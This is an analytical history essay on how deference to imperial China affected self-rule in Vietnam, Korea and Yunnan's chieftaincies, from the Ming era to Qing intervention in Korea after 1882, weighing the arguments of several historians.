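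Nguyễn Huệ had become emperor to fight the Qing. To make peace, he then apologised to the Qing emperor, sent tribute and received investiture as king. According to Yu, the Qing asked the Tây Sơn for less tribute than they had required from the Lê. Ngô Thì Nhậm, who compiled the Tây Sơn's letters to the Qing from 1789 to 1799, titled his collection with the term *bang giao*, which implies no difference in rank between the two sides.

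The Mạc tried to defer for twelve years before any fighting, and ended up with a lower title and less land. Nguyễn Huệ destroyed an army first, and got the title of king and a lighter tribute. Both apologised, so the apology cannot explain why their terms differed. Nguyễn Huệ's victory probably explains it, though the two cases involve different dynasties and emperors. The Lê king's investiture brought him an army, which is more than most tributaries could expect, but the army could not keep him on his throne.

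### What each court made of the name Việt Nam

When the Nguyễn overthrew the Tây Sơn in 1802, Gia Long also used two titles. Yu dates Gia Long's proclamation as emperor to May 1802, before he had taken the north. At about the same time he sent the Qing a letter that survives only in a French translation, where his title is *roi*, "king". The Japanese historian Suzuki Chusei thinks the original word must have meant "chief", because Gia Long could not call himself king to the Qing before they had made him one.

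The governor-general in Guangdong seems to have changed even this title, to "Chief of Nông Nại", after an old name for the area around Saigon. Yu suggests this is why Beijing did not at first object to the name Nam Việt, which was also in the letter. If so, a border official had again changed how a Vietnamese ruler described himself before the emperor saw it.

After the 1803 compromise over Nam Việt, each court explained the new name in its own way. The Jiaqing emperor said he had put *Việt* first to show that the country kept its old territory, and *Nam* last to mark its new status as a tributary. In the Nguyễn court annals, he gives way because he "feared losing our friendship", and *Nam* refers to the country's growth southward and its new mandate to rule. Baldanza calls the result a draw, arguing against Benedict Anderson, the historian of nationalism, who described the name as a scornful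 Qing invention. "Draw" is about right, since Gia Long got rid of the name An Nam but had to give up the one he wanted.

In 1812 he dropped the compromise and went back to the old name Đại Việt without telling the Qing. His son Minh Mạng (1820–1840) announced the name Đại Nam in 1838, and the next year had a jade seal made for the "Son of Heaven" of Đại Nam. Officials stamped it on domestic papers and on letters to foreign countries other than the Qing.

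Yu reports that the Qing vaguely knew about the new name and did nothing. He attributes this to the Opium War and the rebellions that followed, but also thinks Vietnam had become unimportant to the Qing. They sent officials from the capital to invest a king of Ryukyu, but a provincial judge from Guangxi to invest a king of Vietnam. Minh Mạng's claim was at least as bold as the one that had enraged Jiajing three centuries earlier. The rule against a second emperor had not changed, but the Qing had less attention and fewer soldiers to spare to enforce it.

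By then the relationship also required little of Vietnam. *Tributary Relations of Vietnam and Japan with China during the Feudal Period* (Nguyen, 2018) lists the tribute the Qing required in 1803: two pieces of ivory, two rhinoceroses (presumably their horns), three hundred rolls of silk and other cloth, some incense and scented wood, and 45 kilograms each of cardamom and betel nut. Vietnam owed this tribute every two years and delivered two together every four. In 1839 the Qing cut the requirement to one tribute every four years.

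### Champa and Vietnam's own tributaries

Champa also sent tribute to the Ming but gained much less from it. In 1471 the Lê emperor Thánh Tông captured the Cham capital and broke the kingdom's power. A smaller Champa survived further south, where Trịnh Duy Liêu later waited for his ship. The Ming did not go to war over the conquest. Neither Kang nor his critic Hui lists any Chinese war against Vietnam between 1428 and 1788.

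Thánh Tông was himself a Ming tributary in good standing. Deferring to Beijing did not prevent him from conquering Champa, another tributary, and a quiet northern border may well have made the conquest easier. Champa's deference may have protected it from the Ming, but it needed protection from Vietnam.

Vietnamese rulers also had tributaries of their own, on the Chinese model. They set how often envoys should come, which route they should take, how many people they should bring and what gifts they should offer. In 1815 Gia Long listed thirteen countries that paid him tribute. They included England, France and Burma, although Burma did not contact the Vietnamese court until 1822 or 1823. Two others, "Water Haven" and "Fire Haven", were tribes that sent people to trade and had no word for tribute in their language.

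Yu thinks only Cambodia and the Lao kingdoms of Vientiane and Luang Prabang really qualified. They found Vietnam an unreliable protector, and deferring to one strong neighbour did not satisfy the other. Chao Anou, the king of Vientiane, started a war against Siam in 1827, lost, and asked Minh Mạng for help. Minh Mạng sent him home with a military escort. When Siam threatened him again, he fled to a neighbouring ruler, who handed him over to the Siamese. In Cambodia, rival factions paid tribute to Siam and Vietnam in the hope of winning the throne.

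### Did the Vietnamese mean it?

Historians disagree about whether the Vietnamese accepted a lower rank or only acted as if they did. In *Beyond the Bronze Pillars* (2005), Liam Kelley argues that they accepted it, drawing on poems that Vietnamese envoys wrote on their journeys to Beijing between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries. He concludes that these educated men identified deeply with the civilisation they shared with China and regarded their kingdom's lower place in it as natural. If he is right, later nationalists were wrong to assume that the envoys bowed only to prevent an invasion.

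Yu argues that the Nguyễn saw the relationship as "mere formality" and considered themselves the Qing's equals. His evidence comes mostly from court annals, official terminology, and the names and seals the emperors used at home. He also shows that they looked down on the Manchus. In 1830 Minh Mạng told his attendants not to imitate Qing clothes and hair, which he thought barbarian, and he also criticised the Qianlong emperor's poetry. Nguyễn rulers called their own subjects the "Han people", implying that the Vietnamese were now the true heirs of Chinese civilisation.

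Neither historian's sources can be taken as private opinion. The Nguyễn court chose envoys for their literary skill and expected them to compete with Chinese and Korean scholars in writing verse, so their poems were part of the job. These men were also among the most attached to Chinese learning. The court annals were written for the dynasty, and their compilers had good reason to present its emperors as inferior to no one. The poems and the annals also come from different people, and an envoy could think his country's rank proper while his emperor resented it.

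Some of the disagreement disappears if we separate Chinese civilisation from the country that claimed to be its centre. Gia Long talked about Ming history with his attendants late into the night, and his law code is almost a copy of the Qing one. Minh Mạng's contempt for the Qing was based on Chinese standards of dress and poetry. Both men could accept the classics completely and still think that the emperor in Beijing had no special right to them. This is close to Baldanza's view, and it is awkward for Kang's argument, which requires both sides to accept the ranking. Kang and his colleagues write that the Vietnamese court "explicitly recognized its unequal status", which accurately describes what the court told China.

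But some of Yu's own examples suggest that rank was more than a formality to the Nguyễn. In 1840 Minh Mạng learned that the Qing had placed his envoys below those of Korea, Laos, Siam and Ryukyu. He was willing to rank below Korea, which he considered a country of letters, but not below the others. He said that if it happened again, Vietnam should leave the tributary system and face the consequences.

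Investiture also remained valuable at home almost to the end. An 1874 treaty between France and Vietnam declared Vietnam fully independent, which ruled out sending tribute to China. In 1883 two powerful officials deposed an emperor after three days and replaced him with Hiệp Hòa. French troops were blocking the road north, so Hiệp Hòa obtained Qing permission to send a mission by sea to ask for investiture. The same two officials had him poisoned before he received it.

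## Korea's change of overlord, 1592–1644

A Ming army helped to save the throne of the king of Korea, a Ming tributary, two centuries before the Qing failed to save the Lê king. This put Korea under an obligation to the Ming just as the Ming began to lose control of the north-east, and within forty years a new power there was demanding the same deference from Korea.

### Why the Ming sent an army

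Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who ruled Japan, invaded Korea in 1592 and quickly overran it. The Wanli emperor (1572–1620) sent infantry, cavalry and ships, and kept some forces in Korea after the Japanese left in 1598. *Comforting fictions* notes that he also repeatedly announced that huge armies were coming from the Ming's distant tributaries, as though tribute were a military alliance.

Hui, drawing on the political scientist Yuan-kang Wang, writes that the Ming were reluctant to send troops but did so because Hideyoshi had made clear that his real target was China. The war cost the Ming treasury more than 7.8 million taels of silver (about 290 tonnes), or roughly two years' revenue. At the rate the Ming had demanded in 1379, Korea would have needed about 780 years to pay that much in silver tribute.

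The Ming probably spent this much defending Korea because Hideyoshi's army was marching towards China, not to reward Korea's deference. They had not gone to war for Champa, another tributary, when Vietnam attacked it in 1471 with an army that was marching away from China. Korea lay on the road to Beijing, so the Ming might well have fought there even if it had never sent tribute. Two centuries of regular embassies probably made it easier to send an army, since the Ming knew the Korean court and could expect its cooperation.

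Korea also lost some of its self-rule by accepting Ming help while the war lasted. Ming commanders ignored the king and his officials or treated them haughtily. Ming soldiers ravaged the countryside, and Koreans had to feed them, sometimes leaving their own troops short of food. Ming envoys bypassed the Koreans and negotiated directly with the Japanese. One Ming negotiator claimed that the peninsula was Ming territory, and his Japanese counterpart rejected the claim. The claim was a bargaining position in talks with Japan, and the Ming did not go on to send governors to Korea.

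Korea could also use the Ming army's authority. When King Seonjo quarrelled with the Jurchens over people who crossed the northern border to poach ginseng, he asked a Ming general to write to them. The general told the Jurchens to respect the border and not to deal with Koreans without the emperor's knowledge.

The Ming could have tried to stay in Korea after 1598. Kang believes that they had the resources to move against Korea and chose not to. Yuan-kang Wang argues instead that Ming military power had been falling since the Mongols defeated the dynasty at Tumu in 1449, and he connects the taxes for the Korean war with a rise in rebellions at home. Wang has the better case. The Ming already had soldiers in Korea, which made a takeover easier to begin, but they would have had to keep feeding and paying them, which had ruined the occupation of Vietnam.

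### The debt

Koreans called their debt to the Ming *chaejo chiŭn*, the "favours of restoration". Some officials began to worship Chinese generals and gods of war, including Lord Guan. The historian Yuanchong Wang explains in a book review that Lord Guan's cult reached Korea with the Ming troops.

Quartermain (2018), in *Besieged on a Frozen Mountain Top*, suggests that the government may have encouraged this gratitude because the king had lost face and much of his authority during the war. People who credited the emperor's benevolence with saving the country had less reason to ask why the king had failed to. The Ming also regularly cited the debt when they wanted Korean soldiers and supplies.

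They soon wanted both. Nurhaci, a Jurchen leader, had grown rich by selling ginseng and furs at Ming frontier markets. In 1592 he had offered to send troops to fight the Japanese in Korea. The Ming turned him down but praised his loyalty and gave him the title "dragon-tiger general". In 1616 he declared himself khan of his own state, the Later Jin, and the Ming prepared for war with him.

### Kwanghaegun between two powers

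Kwanghaegun, king since 1608, did not want another war in a country that had barely recovered from the last one. He pointed out that Goryeo had once survived by paying tribute to the Song and to an earlier Jurchen dynasty at the same time. Many of his officials disagreed, partly out of gratitude to the Ming. Some used a Ming rule that tributaries should not deal directly with one another as an excuse to rebuff Nurhaci. Korea had been ignoring this rule for two centuries in its dealings with the Jurchens and Japan.

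Goryeo's precedent helped little because the Ming were asking for soldiers, whom Korea could not easily give to both sides. Kwanghaegun resisted for a while, then agreed. In 1619 Joseon sent 13,000 men north to join a Ming expedition, and the Later Jin destroyed the combined army at Sarhu.

Joseon otherwise avoided major clashes with the Later Jin and sold them large quantities of cloth, clothing, paper and salt. Korea was still not entirely safe, because Kwanghaegun could not stop the Ming from using his territory, even if he kept his own army at home. In the early 1620s Later Jin troops chased Ming forces about fifty miles into the country.

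A rival faction overthrew Kwanghaegun in 1623 and put King Injo on the throne. Injo justified the coup partly by saying that Kwanghaegun had abandoned the Ming, but he did very little to help the Ming himself. Quartermain finds no sign that he was ever really willing to fight the Later Jin. He had other worries, including a coup attempt that nearly removed him in 1624.

### A younger brother, 1627

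Hong Taiji, who had succeeded his father Nurhaci, invaded Korea in 1627. Only some of his reasons concerned Korea's attitude to the Ming. A Ming general, Mao Wenlong, was based on a Korean island with an army that Joseon helped to feed, and his men were luring Chinese farmers away from Later Jin land. The Ming had closed their markets to the Later Jin, whose people were starving, so Hong Taiji needed to trade elsewhere. He also wanted Korea to recognise him as khan, which would strengthen him at home as a new ruler. Park thinks foreign deference helped the Chinese emperor in much the same way.

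Injo's court fled to Ganghwa Island, off the west coast, and started negotiating almost at once. The two sides agreed not to interfere in each other's domains, and Korea became the younger brother of the Later Jin. Korea also agreed to give up the Ming reign title, but in practice it left the title out only occasionally. One argument at court was that the Chinese had already approved of peace with the Later Jin, so Korea could hardly refuse it alone.

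For the next nine years Joseon remained a vassal of the Ming emperor in Beijing while recognising Hong Taiji, in Manchuria, as an elder brother. Its disputes with Hong Taiji were mostly about ginseng. In 1631 Joseon executed two Koreans in Seoul, in front of his envoy, for gathering ginseng on his land. In 1633 he complained that Korean traders had cut the price from sixteen taels to nine. He was not yet asking Korea to choose between him and the Ming. In 1634 he tried to make use of Korea's loyalty to the Ming by asking Injo to help persuade them to accept that Liaodong was his.

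That changed in 1636, when Hong Taiji declared himself emperor of the Qing. A king could have both a lord and an elder brother, but in the Korean view there was only one emperor. Hong Taiji sent envoys to announce his new title and expected congratulations. An official named Hong Ik-han argued that if Korea recognised the title, it would soon be paying tribute, and that it would be better to execute the envoys. The court refused to meet them, and they went home.

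### The siege of Namhan

Late in 1636 Hong Taiji invaded with close to 100,000 men. Injo tried to reach Ganghwa again, but the Qing cut the road, so he went to the mountain fortress of Namhan, about twenty kilometres south of Seoul. Its steep slopes and twelve kilometres of wall kept out both the Qing and the Korean relief forces. No Ming army came to rescue him, and within about ten days soldiers were eating dead horses.

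Quartermain compares the diaries of two men who were inside the fortress. Kim Sang-heon, a senior minister, opposed a quick peace. He once tore up the court's reply to Hong Taiji and then asked the king to execute him for it. Nam Geup, a junior military official who defended the wall, thought the war was unwinnable and blamed the people who had insulted Hong Taiji. He reported that soldiers in the infirmary were saying, "Every time I see a renowned scholar then I want to clutch my dagger."

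The court's language changed as food ran out. At first its letters called the Qing "slave-thieves", and Hong Taiji replied politely, asking what kind of slaves the Qing were supposed to be. Within about four weeks, by the middle of the first lunar month of 1637, the letters called Korea "the small country" and the Qing "the great country". These were the ordinary terms of *sadae*, which the court now applied to a ruler it had called a barbarian.

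Then the Qing set up cannon outside the walls, and Korean generals came to the king's quarters demanding that he hand over the opponents of peace. News arrived that Ganghwa had fallen, along with members of the royal family and the tablets of the royal ancestors. Injo came down from the fortress about six weeks after he had entered it, and bowed to Hong Taiji in three sets of three. (*Comforting fictions* counts eight prostrations.)

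### Did loyalty to the Ming bring on the war?

The case for blaming loyalty is that Hong Taiji wanted recognition, Korea refused it out of duty to the Ming, and he invaded. Yun Jip, an official who opposed peace, wrote to the king shortly before the invasion that the Ming were like Korea's parents, and that he would rather see the country destroyed than fail to do what was right.

Nam Geup agreed that the refusal had caused the war. In a note after his diary, he wrote that the Qing wanted China and had no interest in Korea, so they would have left it alone if it had not opposed them. He was probably too optimistic, since the Qing cared a good deal about Korean markets and the supplies Joseon was still sending to Ming troops. But recognising the new emperor would at least have removed the most obvious reason for an invasion in 1636.

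Quartermain thinks historians have taken the talk of loyalty too literally. In his reading, officials on both sides cared most about the Korean state and disagreed about when to surrender and on what terms. Kim Sang-heon's diary supports this reading. Kim wanted to fight first and make peace afterwards, and he was angriest about the plan to give the Qing the crown prince, who would one day have charge of the royal shrine. He dated the diary by the Ming emperor's reign, so he wasn't hiding his sympathies from the Qing and could have said so if loyalty to the Ming had been his main reason for resisting.

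However, both diaries begin after the Qing invasion had begun. They are good evidence of why men under siege argued over surrender, but less so of why the court had turned the envoys away months earlier. In Nam Geup's record, Hong Ik-han's argument at that earlier point was explicitly about loyalty to the Ming.

The refusal also makes sense if Injo was not especially loyal to the Ming. He had taken the throne by accusing the previous king of betraying them, and if he now recognised a second emperor, his enemies could accuse him of the same. His officials had reason to be careful too, because after the war their rivals denounced the advocates of peace as traitors. Korean politicians had spent years using loyalty to the Ming against one another, which was enough to make the change of overlord difficult even without sincere belief in the Ming.

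### The terms of 1637

The Qing imposed much harsher terms than they had ten years earlier. The list below draws on Quartermain's account, *Comforting fictions* and the encyclopedia article *Qing invasion of Joseon*.

| Subject | What the Qing required | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| The Ming | Korea had to end relations, stop using the Ming era name, and give up the Ming patent of investiture, seal and jade books | Ming dates survived in private writing |
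| Calendar | Korea had to adopt the Qing calendar | Official letters to the Qing used it |
| Hostages | Two princes, including the crown prince | The Qing released the crown prince in 1645 |
| Opponents of peace | Korea had to hand them over | The Qing executed three, including Yun Jip and Hong Ik-han |
| Tribute | Large payments, including people | Joseon sent at least one mission every year |
| Troops | Help in Qing wars | The Qing called for Korean troops against the Ming and later against the Russians |

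A Qing commander also asked how Korean officials would behave if a letter came from the Ming. The officials answered that they would receive it sitting down and facing south, as a superior would. The Ming still held Beijing, but the Korean court would now rank them below its own king.

Ordinary Koreans suffered more than the court. The Qing took thousands of prisoners, perhaps tens of thousands, and many never came home. Na Man-gap, another diarist of the siege, wrote about how the Manchus treated them. According to Maxwell School's *The Diary of 1636*, which introduces an English translation of his work, he also covered the postwar arguments about loyalty and women's conduct.

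### What Korea kept

Injo remained king until he died in 1649, and his dynasty lasted until 1910. The Qing had captured Injo, his heir and much of his family, and their army controlled the capital. They could have chosen another king or sent a governor, as Yongle had done in Vietnam, but they left Injo's government in place. Korean officials went on collecting taxes and judging Koreans under Korean law, apart from the border cases that Chen describes. Nam Geup got a post at the royal ancestral shrine.

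Hong Taiji had good reasons to leave Korea. His priority was the war with the Ming, and a Korean government that sent him supplies and soldiers was more useful than a province he would have to garrison. He could have reasoned this way without respecting the rules of tribute. But tribute gave him a ready way to take what he wanted without governing the country, because Injo and his officials already knew how to be vassals.

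The worst demands also eased sooner than they had under the early Ming. *Comforting fictions* finds that Qing relations with Joseon moved "rather quickly" from coercion to ordinary tribute, and that by the late seventeenth century the two courts dealt with each other mainly through embassies, investiture and the calendar. Neither court kept a permanent representative in the other's capital.

Joseon also went back to using praise to constrain the emperor, as it had under the Ming. When the Yongzheng and Qianlong emperors tried to tighten security along the Yalu in the eighteenth century, the Joseon court appealed to the great country's kindness to the small one, and eventually persuaded the Qing to keep their soldiers away from the Korean border.

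### Loyalty to a dead dynasty

After the Qing took Beijing in 1644, many Koreans still regarded the Ming as China's rightful dynasty. Scholars put the last Ming emperor's reign title on their private papers, some as late as the end of the nineteenth century. They called Qing envoys "barbarian messengers". Koreans left this loyalty out of their letters to Beijing but did not otherwise keep it private. The court itself protected several places in Seoul where people worshipped Ming emperors.

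King Hyojong (1649–1659) repeatedly planned an expedition to take revenge on the Qing but never sent one. In 1676, under a later king, the government held a military examination that 17,652 men passed, the largest number in the dynasty's history, but again no expedition followed.

After the Ming fell, Korean scholars began to call their country *sojunghwa*, the "small central civilisation", and to say it was the last place where true civilisation survived. Hwang Gyeong-won, an eighteenth-century scholar, argued that propriety determined whether a country was central or barbarian, and that this applied to China as well as to peoples considered barbarian. This let Koreans keep the old ranking of civilised and uncivilised peoples but put themselves at the top. It didn't necessarily make them kinder to people from the former Ming empire. An essay on UCLA's Korean history site notes that Joseon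 isolated people who arrived from former Ming territory, just as it did arrivals from Japan and Manchuria.

*Comforting fictions* points out that Korea kept most steadily to the forms of tribute in the period when Koreans were sure that China's rulers were uncivilised. This counts against Kang's explanation of the peace. He could reply that Koreans still believed in hierarchy and objected only to who was at the top. But a shared belief in hierarchy had not prevented the war of 1636, which began as a dispute over who was at the top. After 1637 the Koreans had not changed their minds about the Manchus, but they had lost two wars to them.

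## Deference that did not preserve self-rule: Yunnan's chieftains and Korea after 1882

Korea and Vietnam make deference look safer than it was, because both countries survived. Studies of tributary kingdoms rarely include rulers who deferred to the emperor and later lost their lands to him, since those lands became part of China. This survivor bias also affects the war counts, because once a kingdom becomes a province, its people's wars against the court are counted as rebellions rather than wars between states.

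Hui uses Yunnan to make the comparison, because it borders Vietnam and its early history was much like Vietnam's.

### From kingdom to province

Until the Ming divided it, "Yunnan" meant the whole plateau that now forms the provinces of Yunnan and Guizhou, in south-western China. The Han dynasty forced two of the plateau's rulers to surrender in 110 and 109 BCE, just after conquering northern Vietnam. In both places the Han set up an administration but left local rulers in charge. The plateau broke away much earlier than Vietnam. Hui dates the kingdom of Nanzhao from 750 and notes that the Tang dynasty recognised it and wanted its help against Tibet. Nanzhao's successor, Dali, lasted from 937 to 1253. By the time the Mongols attacked, the plateau had governed itself for about five centuries and Vietnam for about three.

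The Mongols defeated Dali quickly in 1253 and made Yunnan a province in 1276. According to *Upland leaders of the internal frontier and Ming governance of western Yunnan* (Daniels 2019), Dali's political, social and religious institutions continued under the new province, and the Ming, rather than the Mongols, transformed the society.

The Ming conquered Yunnan in 1381–1382. They regarded it as Chinese territory to be recovered from the retreating Mongols, and claimed northern Korea on similar grounds. Korea kept the disputed land, and Vietnam drove the Ming out after twenty years of occupation, but Yunnan remained Chinese.

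### What a chieftain gave and received

The Ming governed much of the south-west through native chieftains, or *tusi*, hereditary local rulers who held titles from the emperor. This was cheaper than sending officials and soldiers everywhere. *Between Officialdom and Nativeness* (Karlach 2025) describes this arrangement in the south-west, especially in Mahu, an area of southern Sichuan across the river from Yunnan. The court gave chieftains Chinese surnames, military titles and the right to pass their position on to their heirs. The chieftains taxed their own people and kept the money. In return, they sent the court goods and supplied soldiers, known as "native troops", for its campaigns.

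On paper, this looks much like the position of a Korean or Vietnamese king, who also sent gifts, received a seal and taxed his own subjects. Chieftains could also have two identities, as Vietnamese rulers did. The Nuosu, the people Karlach studies, called such men *nzymo* and considered them sovereign rulers.

The difference was that the court meant the chieftain's position to be temporary. Ideally, a chieftain began as a military ally, learned court etiquette and became a native civil official. The court would then replace him with a career official from elsewhere, who could not leave the post to his son. The Chinese term for this last step is *gaitu guiliu*, roughly "replacing native rulers with appointed officials". In theory, a chieftain who had adopted Chinese ways, or a descendant educated in a state frontier school, could become a career official himself. Karlach finds that this rarely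 happened. The court more often brought in outsiders, and many of the old ruling families fell into obscurity.

A chieftain who deferred well therefore helped prepare his own replacement. Korean and Vietnamese kings also studied the emperor's classics and copied his ceremonies, but under the rules of tribute a king who mastered them kept his throne.

### How the court took over

The Ming first gained control over who could inherit. An encyclopedia article, Knowledge (XXG)'s *Yunnan under Ming rule*, lists the main rules for chieftains there:

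| Year | Rule |
|---|---|
| 1436 | Chieftains had to give the court family trees naming their sons and nephews |
| 1441 | They had to provide four copies and update them every three years |
| 1489 | The state would act as regent if the heir was under 15 |
| 1555 | Chieftains could not marry across the border or communicate with "outer barbarians" |

Some chieftains may have welcomed the early rules, since an heir on the official list was presumably harder for an uncle or cousin to push aside. The rule of 1489 was more dangerous, because nearly every ruling family eventually has a child as heir. King T'aejong of Korea had picked his own heir in 1418, but a chieftain in Yunnan had to choose from names already on file with the court. The 1555 rule also took away contacts that Korean and Vietnamese kings always kept.

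Hui writes that the Ming also sent millions of Han Chinese to the south-west, some as farming soldiers and some as ordinary peasants, and that they gradually outnumbered the indigenous population. Their settlement probably did more than any rule about inheritance to make direct government affordable. In Vietnam, the Ming had to ship in rice for a garrison surrounded by hostile people, whereas settlers in Yunnan could grow food, pay taxes and fight.

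Revolts usually made things worse for the chieftains. After each round of rebellion, the Ming interfered more in the chieftains' promotions, punishments and successions. In 1413, while his armies were still fighting rebels in Vietnam, Yongle made part of the plateau into the separate province of Guizhou so that his officials could govern it more directly. The Ming left Vietnam in 1427, but they kept working to absorb the south-west even as they pulled back from Inner Asia and the coast.

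The early Qing continued to extend direct rule in Yunnan and Guizhou through Wu Sangui, a general who governed Yunnan and later rebelled. The Yongzheng emperor (r. 1723–1735) began a much larger campaign. His officials used persuasion and force to depose hereditary rulers across five provinces and put their lands under regular administration.

*Empire in the Southwest* (2010), an article on the early Qing reforms, reports that by January 1728 civil and military officials in four provinces were calling the abolition of chieftainships "senseless" and "wantonly destructive of life and property". These complaints are about waste and bloodshed, whereas a Korean envoy would have argued that the emperor owed something to loyal vassals.

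The replacement of chieftains was uneven and incomplete. Karlach shows that the court deposed and reappointed the ruling clans of Mahu several times. After one removal, they retreated deep into the mountains and largely disappeared from the official record for a century, until trouble on the frontier forced the court to reinstate them. The historians Wen and Huang find that in north-western Guizhou, the institutions of the Yi (the larger group to which the Nuosu belong) survived in part until the 1950s.

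Mahu is a useful case because the same families held, lost and regained the same kind of title. The court restored the title when it needed someone to control a place that it could not. The clans' behaviour also mattered, as Karlach finds that they sometimes leaned towards the court and sometimes away from it. But the families who regained their offices had spent the previous century in the mountains, beyond the court's reach, rather than proving their loyalty.

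Some communities kept their self-rule without holding any title. The people of Iron Chain Gorge, in western Yunnan, resisted so fiercely that the Ming could not govern them, either directly or through chieftains, until the 1570s. They seem to have had more freedom than many of the chieftains who supplied soldiers to the court.

### Why Yunnan and not Vietnam

Hui argues that the outcomes differed mainly because Vietnam and Korea were farther away and were more united, which made their resistance more effective.

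Distance is the weaker explanation. The Ming ruled from Nanjing when they invaded Yunnan in 1381 and Vietnam in 1406, and Kunming and Hanoi are both about 1,750 kilometres from Nanjing in a straight line. Seoul is less than half as far from Beijing as Kunming is. Straight-line distances ignore mountains, rivers and disease, but the south-west had many of these obstacles too.

Unity explains more of the difference between Yunnan and Vietnam. The Mongols had destroyed Dali as a kingdom, and nobody restored it to lead a war against the Ming. Vietnam's rebels were also divided at first, but they had a recent kingdom to fight for and a claimant from its old royal house. The chieftain system probably made unity harder still, because each chieftain held his title directly from the emperor and might gain from a rival's disgrace.

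Military capacity depended partly on unity. The chieftains had soldiers, but the emperor could call on them, and in Guangxi he relied on such troops to hold off the Vietnamese. Hui writes that Korea and Vietnam had borrowed China's centralised bureaucracy, which let them tax a whole country and put a national army under one command. Kang thinks this borrowing helped keep the peace by spreading shared values, but in Hui's account it made the neighbours harder to conquer.

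Korea's experience with the Mongols supports her. Goryeo fought them for about three decades before submitting in 1258. It then had to give up northern Korea, accept Mongol garrisons and administrators, and build a thousand warships for an invasion of Japan. This was a severe loss of self-rule, but Goryeo kept its dynasty and recovered the north in 1356, when the Mongols were weaker. Dali, which fell quickly, never became a kingdom again.

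Kang could reply that this comparison is unfair because chieftains were not kings. They held offices inside the empire, and nobody had promised to leave them alone for ever. The objection is serious because the court did have different intentions for chieftains. But the kind of title a ruler held doesn't determine who governed. The Ming gave Mạc Đăng Dung a title that sounded like a provincial office, and he went on ruling much of Vietnam without Chinese tax collectors.

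The reply also reintroduces survivor bias. The plateau was a kingdom until the Mongols conquered it in 1253, which is why it had only chieftains in Ming times. Counting only recognised states with settled borders leaves out places that could not defend their borders.

It is also uncertain whether Korea and Vietnam would have stayed outside China. In 1883 the Qing diplomat Zeng Jize told the French that Vietnam belonged to China. Hui suggests that French rule in Vietnam and Japanese rule in Korea may have helped keep them out of the modern Chinese state. This is hard to test, and she notes that Manchuria and Taiwan returned to China after Japanese rule. But Zeng made his claim just as the Qing were taking much more control over Korea than they had for two centuries.

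### Seoul under Qing troops

Korea is a harder case for Kang than Yunnan, because in 1882 it had a king, an old border and almost 250 years of steady deference to the Qing. The Qing's new foreign office, the Zongli yamen, had also told a Western government in 1871 that Korea was a tributary but that China "has never interfered" with its politics, religion or laws. In 1879 it told Japan that everyone knew Korea was both dependent on China and autonomous.

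This ambiguity had been useful to both countries. When British, French and American ships arrived, the Koreans sent them to China, saying that vassals could not conduct foreign relations. The Chinese then told them Korea's affairs were not China's responsibility.

In 1882 soldiers in Seoul mutinied over their pay and conditions. The king's father, known as the Daewongun, had governed for his son Gojong in the 1860s and returned to power during the mutiny. The Qing sent 3,000 troops to suppress the mutiny. Qing officers invited the Daewongun to their camp, seized him and held him in China until 1885. The Qing had also taken Korean princes in 1637, but that was after a war against Korea. In 1882 the two countries were at peace, and Gojong was still sending tribute.

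The troops occupied the capital for three years. They left in 1885 because the Qing and Japan agreed that both would withdraw, and Korea was not a party to the agreement. *Comforting fictions* lists the other new things that the Qing did in Korea, which are arranged here by the part of self-rule they affected:

| Part of self-rule | What the Qing did from 1882 |
|---|---|
| Defence | Stationed soldiers in Seoul and sent gunboats into Korean harbours |
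| Law | Won extraterritorial rights for Chinese merchants, so that Korean courts could not try them, in the treaty ports and in the interior |
| Taxes | Secured low tariffs on Chinese goods and helped set up a customs service, staffed largely from China's own |
| Public finance | Lent money to the Korean government and became involved in its finances |
| Communications | Built and ran the first overland telegraph lines connecting Korea to the outside world |
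| Foreign relations | Kept permanent representatives in Seoul and the port cities |

The 1882 trade regulations declared Korea a vassal and described their terms as a favour to it. Owen Denny, an American judge who became Gojong's adviser in 1886, asked what kind of favour this was. He wrote that Chinese merchants had overrun Seoul "while there is not a Korean merchant in all of China". His question was fair, although he was much less interested in the similar privileges that Western countries had in Korea.

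From 1885 to 1894 the Qing representative in Seoul was Yuan Shikai, a young officer who had come with the troops. He did not consider himself an ambassador, so he stayed away from some of the foreign diplomats' meetings. At his banquets he often seated the head of the Korean foreign office below all the foreign representatives, on the grounds that a Korean was a member of China's family and not a guest. Other diplomats had to get out of their sedan chairs at the palace gate and walk, sometimes for several hundred yards, but Yuan rode up to the doors of the audience hall.

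Unlike in Yunnan, China did not annex the territory. Gojong kept his throne, and Korean officials went on governing Koreans. But Korea still lost much of its self-rule. Gojong had seen the Qing carry off his father, and he owed China money, so he could not easily refuse Yuan's advice.

### An old overlord or a new empire?

The historian Kirk Larsen argues that the Qing behaved in Korea much as the British or French behaved elsewhere. His *Tradition, Treaties, and Trade* (2008) describes Korea as part of an informal empire, which the Qing defended to protect both their security and their trade. An informal empire leaves the local government in place but dictates the terms on which it deals with the outside world. *Comforting fictions*, a later article by Larsen, argues that most people would call the Qing's actions imperialism if the British had taken them.

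Earlier historians, including T. F. Tsiang in the 1930s, saw Qing policy as an outdated order's last effort to preserve its traditional relationship with Korea while Japan and the West demanded that Korea be independent. Some evidence supports this view. For more than a decade after 1882, Korea still sent tribute and used the Qing calendar, and the Board of Rites still managed the missions. When a Korean queen dowager died in 1890, the Qing sent a mission of condolence and made a great show of Korea's lower rank.

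However, the older view is hard to reconcile with the Qing encouraging Korea to make treaties, which a government trying to keep everything as it was would not have done. When a Japanese fleet threatened Korea in 1876, the leading Qing statesman Li Hongzhang privately advised the Koreans to negotiate. In 1882 the Qing mediated Korea's first treaties with the United States, Britain and Germany.

Larsen overstates how new the Qing actions were. Ming commanders had ignored a Korean king and negotiated without him in the 1590s, and the Qing had taken soldiers and hostages from Korea after 1637. But the Ming had come to fight a Japanese invasion and left afterward, while the customs officers, telegraph clerks and protected merchants of the 1880s were not there for a war that would end.

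The two views are partly about different things. The Qing may well have wanted what they had always wanted, a loyal and quiet Korea, and used modern methods to get it. Larsen himself calls the result a hybrid of East Asian and Western practices. On self-rule he has the better case, because the Qing themselves described non-interference as the old arrangement in 1871 and abandoned it in 1882.

### What had changed by 1882

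Steamships and telegraphs made intervention easier. In earlier centuries, a Qing emperor who wanted to manage events in Seoul would have had to act on old news and march an army overland. By the 1880s he could learn of a crisis quickly and send troops by sea, and his representative could get instructions in time to act on them.

Rival empires also made it riskier for the Qing to leave Korea alone. For two centuries after 1637, no other power was likely to take Korea from the Qing, so the Qing lost little by letting its kings govern. In 1888 Denny pointed out that Ryukyu belonged to Japan, Vietnam to France and Burma to Britain. All three had been Qing tributaries. A weak or independent-minded Korean government might now let Japan in.

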